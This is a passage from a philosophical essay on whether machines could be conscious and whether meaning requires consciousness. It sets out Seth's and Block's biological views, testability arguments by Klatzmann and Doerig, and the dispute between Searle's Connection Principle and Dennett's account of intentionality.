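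The regulation continues down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves, unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself. Seth connects the brain's guesses with the life of the cell through a quantity called free energy. For sensory signals *s*, the free energy is never less than −ln *p*(*s*), which measures how surprising the signals are according to the system's own model. A creature that keeps its free energy low will therefore tend to stay in the states it expects to be in, such as having a normal temperature. Seth suggests that the brain keeps free energy low when it perceives and that the cell does so when it stays alive, though he admits that scientists still dispute how much this shows.

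Even if all of this is true of us, it may not be true of every conscious being. Our experiences could be about staying alive because they evolved in creatures that had to stay alive. *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner's commentary on Seth, points out that most of the properties it discusses might not be unique to living things. Schwitzgebel imagines a robot that finds cracks in its shell by detecting the light that gets in, repairs them with lacquer, replaces its faulty processors and builds copies of itself. Dennett's survival robot would need many of these abilities to last four hundred years. Seth would say that such a robot regulates itself but doesn't remake its own material as a cell does. He would then have to explain why that difference matters for feeling, and he acknowledges that his case "is not watertight".

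In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), Ned Block defends a biological view closer to Searle's. He distinguishes the roles that states play in a computation from whatever physically fills those roles. According to a summary on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block thinks researchers have neglected the possibility that consciousness depends on what fills the roles. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports that he also argues that introspection can't tell us whether the roles or what fills them matters.

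### The case for other materials

Schwitzgebel argues for being more liberal about which beings could be conscious, although he thinks nobody knows whether machines can be. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and it would be strange if the only conscious beings in it lived here. Some of the others probably have bodies very different from ours. If we discovered creatures whose nervous systems ran on hydraulics, and who cooperated, made plans and built spaceships, we would naturally think they were conscious. It would be suspiciously convenient if only beings with our chemistry were conscious.

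This is a good argument against requiring human nerve cells, but it doesn't refute Seth's position, because the spaceship builders would be alive. It doesn't refute Searle either, since he expressly allowed for Martians with different brains. Schwitzgebel accepts that all conscious beings in the universe might share some feature that silicon chips lack.

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, accept that brains differ from computers in many ways but say that anyone who thinks these differences rule out conscious computers has to show which ones matter. For example, brain activity varies continuously, whereas computers work in separate steps, and in a chaotic system even tiny rounding errors soon lead to a different result. The weather is chaotic too, so a computer can't predict next month's weather exactly, but it can reproduce how hurricanes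 form, how big they get and how fast they move. A digital copy of a brain might similarly diverge from the original in its details but keep whatever matters for consciousness.

Searle would say that a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet. Klatzmann and Doerig deliberately leave that debate aside, so their comparison supports only the claim that a computer could reproduce the brain's patterns, not that those patterns are enough for consciousness. A functionalist can also doubt that today's machines could be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that someone could think consciousness depends on the right computation but deny that ordinary digital hardware can perform it.

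### Whether a test could settle it

Klatzmann and Doerig divide biological views of consciousness by whether they can be tested. One view is that living tissue can process information in ways that no other material can, and that consciousness requires this. Scientists could test this by finding the special process, checking that people are conscious when it occurs and not otherwise, and trying to reproduce it in a machine. Nobody has done all of this for any process. For instance, experiments have linked consciousness to the way nerve cells combine signals in their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't combine signals in the same way.

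Others think that a machine could process information exactly as the brain does and still not be conscious, because of what it is made of. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support this view. They imagine a patient in whom a chip has replaced a part of the brain crucial for consciousness. The chip does everything the tissue did, so the patient gives the same answers in every experiment and insists that she is still conscious. All scientific tests of consciousness ultimately rely on what people say and do, so none could reveal a loss of consciousness.

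They think real cases are getting closer. Surgeons have implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who then reported seeing simple shapes of light. But those electrodes stimulated living nerve cells, so Searle could accept the report. He would have reason to doubt it only if chips had replaced the cells.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that people could try such a chip in their own brains and notice whether anything was missing. This could expose a faulty chip, but with a functionally equivalent one, you would remember the experience the same way and say the same things about it afterwards, whether or not you had felt anything at the time. Schneider has also proposed questioning a machine that has never encountered human talk about consciousness, to see whether it comes up with ideas such as a mind leaving its body. A functionally equivalent robot would pass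 if a person brought up in the same way would, so we couldn't use the result to decide whether Dennett or Searle was right about it.

Looking inside the machine wouldn't settle whether it is conscious either. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Joscha Bach rejects behavioural tests because he regards consciousness as a way a system is organised internally. The proposal is to find out which kind of organisation is needed and build it in a machine. If this succeeded, Bach could call the machine conscious, but Searle could call it an excellent model of something that is conscious in people.

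Evidence from anaesthetics is of limited help here. The biochemist Nick Lane thinks that anaesthetics work by disrupting the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. If he is right, that would link consciousness to life. But someone under an anaesthetic also stops responding, remembering and planning, so a functionalist can say that the drug removes consciousness by stopping the brain from performing these functions.

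Experiments could therefore show that Seth or Cao is right about what brains can do and silicon can't, but they couldn't settle the disagreement between Dennett and Searle, which was about a machine that does everything the brain does. Dennett would count this in his favour, because he thought a difference nobody could ever detect was no difference. He and the psychologist Michael Cohen argued in 2011 that science can't separate consciousness from its functions. Klatzmann and Doerig are more careful, and say that the view they criticise could be true even though no evidence could support it.

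Their objection also applies to the opposite view. If no experiment could show that the patient with the chip has lost consciousness, none could show that she has kept it, because her reports are good evidence only if reports accompany experience in silicon as they do in living tissue. A functionalist can fairly say that it is simpler to assume they do. Searle would reply that he knows from pinching his own arm that a pain is more than the report of it, and that the patient might be reporting a pain that nobody feels.

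## Whether meaning needs consciousness

Suppose Searle is right that a functionally equivalent robot would feel nothing. It could still plan a route to its charger, and the plan would still seem to be about the charger. Dennett would say that it is. In 1990, Searle published an argument that it isn't, which he developed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He concluded that a state can be about something only if it could, in principle, become conscious, and he called this the Connection Principle.

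The principle allows for conscious states that aren't about anything. Searle thought a person can be depressed without being depressed about anything in particular. The principle also allows for unconscious beliefs. You believed the Eiffel Tower was in Paris while you were asleep last night, and Searle thought this belief was as real as any other.

### Water and H<sub>2</sub>O

Searle started from the fact that people always think of a thing in some particular way. A man who knows no chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H<sub>2</sub>O, although they are the same thing. Searle called the way a state presents its object its "aspectual shape". His argument then goes roughly as follows:

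1. Every state that is really about something presents it under some aspect, such as *water* and not *H<sub>2</sub>O*.
2. No facts about behaviour or nerve cells add up to a state's having one aspect and not another.
3. While a belief is unconscious, there is nothing to it except nerve cells and what they are doing.
4. But unconscious beliefs really are about things, so they must have aspects.
5. So an unconscious belief has its aspect only because those nerve cells could produce a conscious thought with that aspect.

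Hardly anyone disputes that thoughts have aspects. Dennett took "aspectual shape" to be another name for the description under which someone thinks of a thing, and he said that Searle had given no good reason why descriptions couldn't be unconscious. A robot's memory might contain one file on water, linked to taps and rivers, and another on H<sub>2</sub>O, linked to hydrogen and oxygen, but no link between them. The robot would go to the tap if you asked it for water, but it might go to a chemistry supplier if you asked it for H<sub>2</sub>O. It seems to represent the same stuff in two ways, and nothing in this example requires it to feel anything.

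Searle would say that we are reading the aspects into the robot. Anything that looks for water is also looking for H<sub>2</sub>O. Even if the robot says it wants one and not the other, we would still have to know what it means by the two words. Here he borrowed an argument from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought that all the facts about how people use a word might fit both "rabbit" and "stage in the life history of a rabbit". Searle concluded that there would be no fact about which of these a zombie meant. Its states would have no aspect, so they wouldn't be about anything. He said that we aren't zombies, and that what we mean is sometimes quite definite.

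Dennett can accept what Searle says about the zombie and add that the same is true of us. In *An Overview of my Work in Philosophy*, Dennett (2010) recalls that he opposed Quine's conclusion as an undergraduate and later came to think that it applied to everyone's thoughts. He can also reject Searle's last step, because a state can have an aspect even if there is no fact about exactly which one, just as a mountain can exist even if there is no fact about exactly where it ends.

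It is also unclear how consciousness would make meaning definite. The feeling of meaning "plus" doesn't seem to rule out Kripke's "quus" any better than a person's past sums do. Searle assumes that conscious thoughts have definite aspects but doesn't explain how they get them.

Searle's argument about nerve cells is weaker. He imagined a perfect science of the brain, with a "brain-o-scope" that could show that a man wanted water but not H<sub>2</sub>O. He said that even then we would have to infer the man's desire from what his nerve cells were doing. But we also have to infer that water is liquid from what its molecules are doing, and Searle thought liquidity was simply a feature of the molecules taken together. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, suggests that Searle has confused what exists with how we know about it. Searle denied that his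 point was about knowledge, but he accepted that two people with exactly the same brain processes would have the same thoughts, so in one sense the nerve cells determine what a man wants.

### What a sleeping man believes

A man in a dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. Searle asked what fact about the man makes this true, given that nothing is going on in his head except nerve cell activity. He answered that the cells could cause the man to think consciously that Denver is the capital. He compared the belief to a bottle of poison, which is poisonous even when it sits unused on a shelf.

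But something can cause a thought about Denver without being about Denver. The smell of pine trees might make someone think of Denver, but the smell isn't about anything. Searle would say that only certain causes in the brain count. He excluded the fatty coating on nerve fibres, for example, which helps produce our thoughts but isn't itself a thought. It is hard to see how he could pick out the right causes without saying that some of them already represent Denver.

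Schröder objects that being able to become conscious doesn't make a state keep its aspect the way a conscious state does. Smith (1999), in *John Searle*, describes unconscious states on Searle's view as mental only derivatively. This is awkward for Searle, because his argument relied on unconscious beliefs being genuinely mental.

Searle might not have objected. He discussed people with chronic back pain who fall asleep but are sometimes woken by their condition during the night. He thought that saying the pain stopped while they slept and saying it continued without their being conscious of it were two ways of describing the same facts. But then the premise that unconscious beliefs are really about things also looks partly like a choice of words, and it can't do much to show that a robot's unconscious plans are not really about things.

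### What "in principle" means

Some beliefs never come to mind because of repression or a brain injury. Searle said these could still become conscious in principle. He gave the same answer to a harder case, in which some people have exactly the brain pattern that goes with wanting water, and go looking for water, but are built so that they can never be aware of wanting it. He said the pattern can still cause a conscious desire, and something in these people must be blocking it. This makes the principle very hard to refute, because one could say the same about almost any state that never becomes conscious.

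In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore looked for a version of the principle that was plausible and also conflicted with cognitive science, as Searle wanted it to. One version says only that somebody could have a conscious thought with the same content as an unconscious one. The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks that children unconsciously follow certain rules of grammar, and since he thinks about those rules consciously, this version doesn't conflict with his theory. Fodor and Lepore also imagined a pill that would let people observe their own minds processing language. Such a pill wouldn't show that linguists' theories were false.

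The principle might instead mean that the same unconscious state could have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore doubted that this was always true. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can often guess its first letter and how many syllables it has. According to one theory, your brain's record of the word is active, but too weakly for you to be conscious of it. If it became conscious, its effects would be so different that it might no longer count as the same state. Fodor and Lepore compared this to Paul Revere shouting that the British were coming. He could have whispered the same message, but the whisper would have been a different event from the shout.

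As they admitted, this is a technical objection. They also complained that Searle had not explained why consciousness should make the difference, rather than the humidity or the time of day. That is a little unfair, since the example of water and H<sub>2</sub>O does suggest that a thinker's point of view matters. But the example doesn't show that only something capable of experience can have a point of view, which Searle also needed to show.

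### Rules that nobody could become aware of

Dennett's main complaint was that the Connection Principle would rule out much of cognitive science. Chomsky's rules of grammar are supposed to be in every child's brain, though no child could discover them by introspection. David Marr, who studied vision, thought the brain begins by making a "primal sketch" of what is in front of the eyes, and nobody is ever aware of it. Dennett said that if the principle is true, these theorists are talking nonsense when they say such states are about grammar or objects.

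Searle accepted this. In his view, the brain contains blind physical processes and consciousness, "but there is nothing else". He gave the example of shaking your head while reading. Fluid moves in your inner ear and sets off nerve signals to your eye muscles, which turn your eyes the opposite way and keep the page steady. It looks as if you were following a rule, but nobody needs a rule to explain it. We also don't see infrared light, but this isn't because we obey a rule against seeing it. Searle made the same objection to Chomsky's rules. A child's brain is built so that it can learn some languages and not others, and Searle thought it added nothing to say that the child unconsciously knows which ones.

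This is a good reason to be suspicious of unconscious rules that merely restate what a system does, but not to reject all unconscious rules. Dennett suspected that Searle chose trivial cases because they make it less tempting to think that enough simple processes could add up to real aboutness. And if a rule explains nothing, being able to become conscious of it would not make it any more useful.

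In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubted that many cognitive scientists cared whether the states they studied counted as "mental". They could stop using the word and carry on as before. Searle thought this would change more than the word, because the explanation would lose its psychological cause and keep only a physical one. But if Marr's theory predicts what people see, no longer calling its states "mental" would not make its predictions any worse.

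### The spider

Suppose that scientists studying a spider's nervous system find one state that varies with the position of a fly in the web, another that corresponds to the best route to the fly, and a third that corresponds to the second-best route. They would naturally say that these states represent the fly and the routes. Dennett pointed out that Searle can't tell them whether they are right. On Searle's view, they may be describing real intentionality if the spider is conscious, but they are only speaking figuratively if it isn't. Searle said that he had no idea whether fleas, grasshoppers, crabs or snails were conscious. He also thought that a creature must first be conscious before it can be more or less so, which meant he couldn't say that the spider was "sort of" conscious and its states were sort of about the fly.

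Searle thought that scientists could find out which animals are conscious. If they discovered what causes consciousness in people, and found the same cause in snakes but not in mites, they could reasonably conclude that snakes were conscious and mites weren't. So he could say that we don't yet know whether the spider's states are about anything. That isn't absurd, because plenty of other facts about spiders are unknown.

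The spider example is still a problem for Searle, and in one way it is worse than Dennett made it. Even if spiders turn out to be conscious, the spider might be aware of the fly but never of the state that ranks the routes. By the Connection Principle, that state would then be about nothing, like the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when we shake our heads. To learn which of the spider's states are about anything, scientists would therefore have to find out which could become conscious. Whatever they found, they could use the same description of those states to predict where the spider will go next and explain why it sometimes takes the wrong route. If consciousness makes no difference to these predictions and explanations, it is hard to see why the spider's states should need it in order to be about the fly.

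### Meaning before consciousness

Dennett thought Searle had the order of explanation backwards. He thought philosophers should first explain how states can be about things, and then use this to explain consciousness. The title of his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), follows that order.

Dennett began by asking how a brain could respond to meanings. A nerve cell reacts only to its immediate physical surroundings, not to what a signal means. But evolution can shape a brain whose blind reactions nearly always make sense. Dennett thinks this arrangement produces a helpful illusion that we deal directly with meanings.

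In 1978, two years before Searle published the Chinese room argument, Dennett imagined being locked in the control room of a giant robot. He concluded that translating the incoming signals into some inner code interprets them only if the translation puts them in a position to guide what the whole robot does. Dennett was therefore concerned with what the signals do, whereas Searle looked for someone who understands them.

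Dennett also appealed to evolution. The first living things were presumably unconscious, like simple toy robots, but he thought some of their states could already be right or wrong about their surroundings. Their intentionality was rudimentary but "as real as intentionality ever gets". More complicated creatures evolved from them, and eventually some were conscious.

Searle could accept that creatures kept track of food and danger before they were conscious, but say that nothing in them was really about food or danger until they became conscious. The order in which tracking and consciousness evolved doesn't settle which explains the other. Dennett's account does make consciousness easier to explain, because it can start from creatures that already do this tracking. Searle has to explain how nerve cells produce both aboutness and experience, and he left that to neuroscientists.

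### Whether the man in the room could understand without knowing it

Dennett had long suspected that the Chinese room argument was really about consciousness. In the December 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle answered that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese at all, "whether conscious or unconscious". This at first seems to conflict with Searle's Connection Principle, which says that all understanding must at least be able to become conscious.

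The two claims are consistent. Searle can say that the argument is about meaning, and that the principle is a further discovery about what meaning requires. The principle also helps him with the old objection that the man might understand Chinese unconsciously. If unconscious understanding must be something he could become aware of, then his failure to find any, however hard he tries, is much better evidence that he has none.

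But this makes the Chinese room depend on a principle that Searle published ten years later and that is more controversial than the story it supports. It also doesn't rule out a block of the kind he allowed in other people. If he does rely on the principle, Dennett's suspicion was partly right, because whether the man understands then depends on consciousness.

### Experience as the source of meaning

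Some later philosophers have gone further than Searle. In 2002 Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that thoughts have a feel of their own, and that much of what our thoughts are about depends on it. When you think that rabbits have tails, they said, you can tell from the experience itself that you aren't thinking about collections of rabbit parts. Philosophers call aboutness that comes from experience phenomenal intentionality, and Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici have defended the stronger view that all aboutness ultimately comes from it.

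This view avoids Searle's trouble with states that are merely capable of becoming conscious, because it starts from experiences that people actually have. But the sleeping man isn't having any, and he still seems to believe that Denver is the capital of Colorado. Mendelovici accepts that such beliefs have contents only derivatively, and she denies that most unconscious processing is about anything. On her view, then, most of what a person believes at any moment lacks the basic kind of aboutness.

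Kriegel answers that an unconscious state is about something if an ideal interpreter would interpret it as being about that thing. The interpreter is conscious, so the aboutness still comes from experience. This is very close to Dennett's intentional stance, except that Dennett didn't think interpreters had any special kind of meaning to pass on. If a robot that felt nothing behaved just as we do, an ideal interpreter would presumably say it had beliefs about chargers and puddles. On Kriegel's view, those beliefs would then have the same kind of meaning as nearly all of ours, and the robot would lack only the kind that our conscious thoughts have.

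### A robot stipulated to be conscious

Searle saw nothing incoherent in the idea of a conscious robot. He imagined factory robots that were too clumsy for delicate work until their makers gave them a low level of consciousness. This made the robots miserable, so engineers replaced them with unconscious ones that behaved exactly the same way. He told the story to show that behaviour doesn't settle whether something is conscious.

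If a robot were conscious, whether Searle could still deny that its thoughts had any meaning would depend on what it was conscious of. A robot that felt only a vague gloom would have an experience that wasn't about anything. A robot might also have experiences that had nothing to do with its speech, like the patient who hears his own voice say that he sees a red object, and then its words wouldn't express its thoughts.

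If the robot consciously wants water, though, and wants it *as* water, it meets Searle's own condition for real intentionality. He also required a network of other beliefs and abilities. He thought that nobody can want a meal in a restaurant without many other beliefs about restaurants and a lot of the practical know-how that he called the Background. But a robot that did everything a person does would have the know-how, and he would have no reason left to treat its other beliefs as imitations. He couldn't object that engineers had built it, since he never thought that mattered. He could only insist that the program didn't make it conscious.

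People who tie meaning to history could still object. Dretske would presumably say that even a conscious robot has no thoughts of its own until it has learned something. That is harder to believe of a robot that looks at a glass of water and longs for it than of one that feels nothing.

Dennett would also agree that the robot's thoughts had meaning, but he didn't think stipulating that it was conscious added anything. In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (1995), he compared consciousness to health. Nobody supposes you could take away a person's health and leave every part of the body working perfectly, because health isn't a further part. He thought philosophers mistakenly treat consciousness as a further part when they imagine removing it and leaving the rest of the mind as it was. On his view, if you had described everything that goes on in the robot, adding that it was conscious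 would be like adding "and she is healthy" to a complete medical report that found nothing wrong.

The philosophers Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger asked why pain needs to hurt, when an alarm that made an animal pull away would work just as well. Dennett replied that in simple animals the alarm may be all there is. In people, other plans can override the alarm, and the struggle leaves behind memories, complaints and resolutions to be more careful. He thought the hurting consisted of effects like these, and that a robot with all of them would wonder, as we do, why its pains had to hurt.

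The comparison with health explains Dennett's view better than it supports it. We accept that health is nothing more than a body in good working order because nothing about health suggests otherwise. But Searle thought a pinch on the arm was enough to suggest that pain is something more than the workings of the body.

Dennett and Searle would both say that a robot which consciously wanted water had a desire that was really about water. They would disagree about states the robot wasn't conscious of. If it stepped round a puddle while thinking about something else, Dennett would say that some state inside it was about the puddle, but Searle would say so only if the robot could have become conscious of that state.
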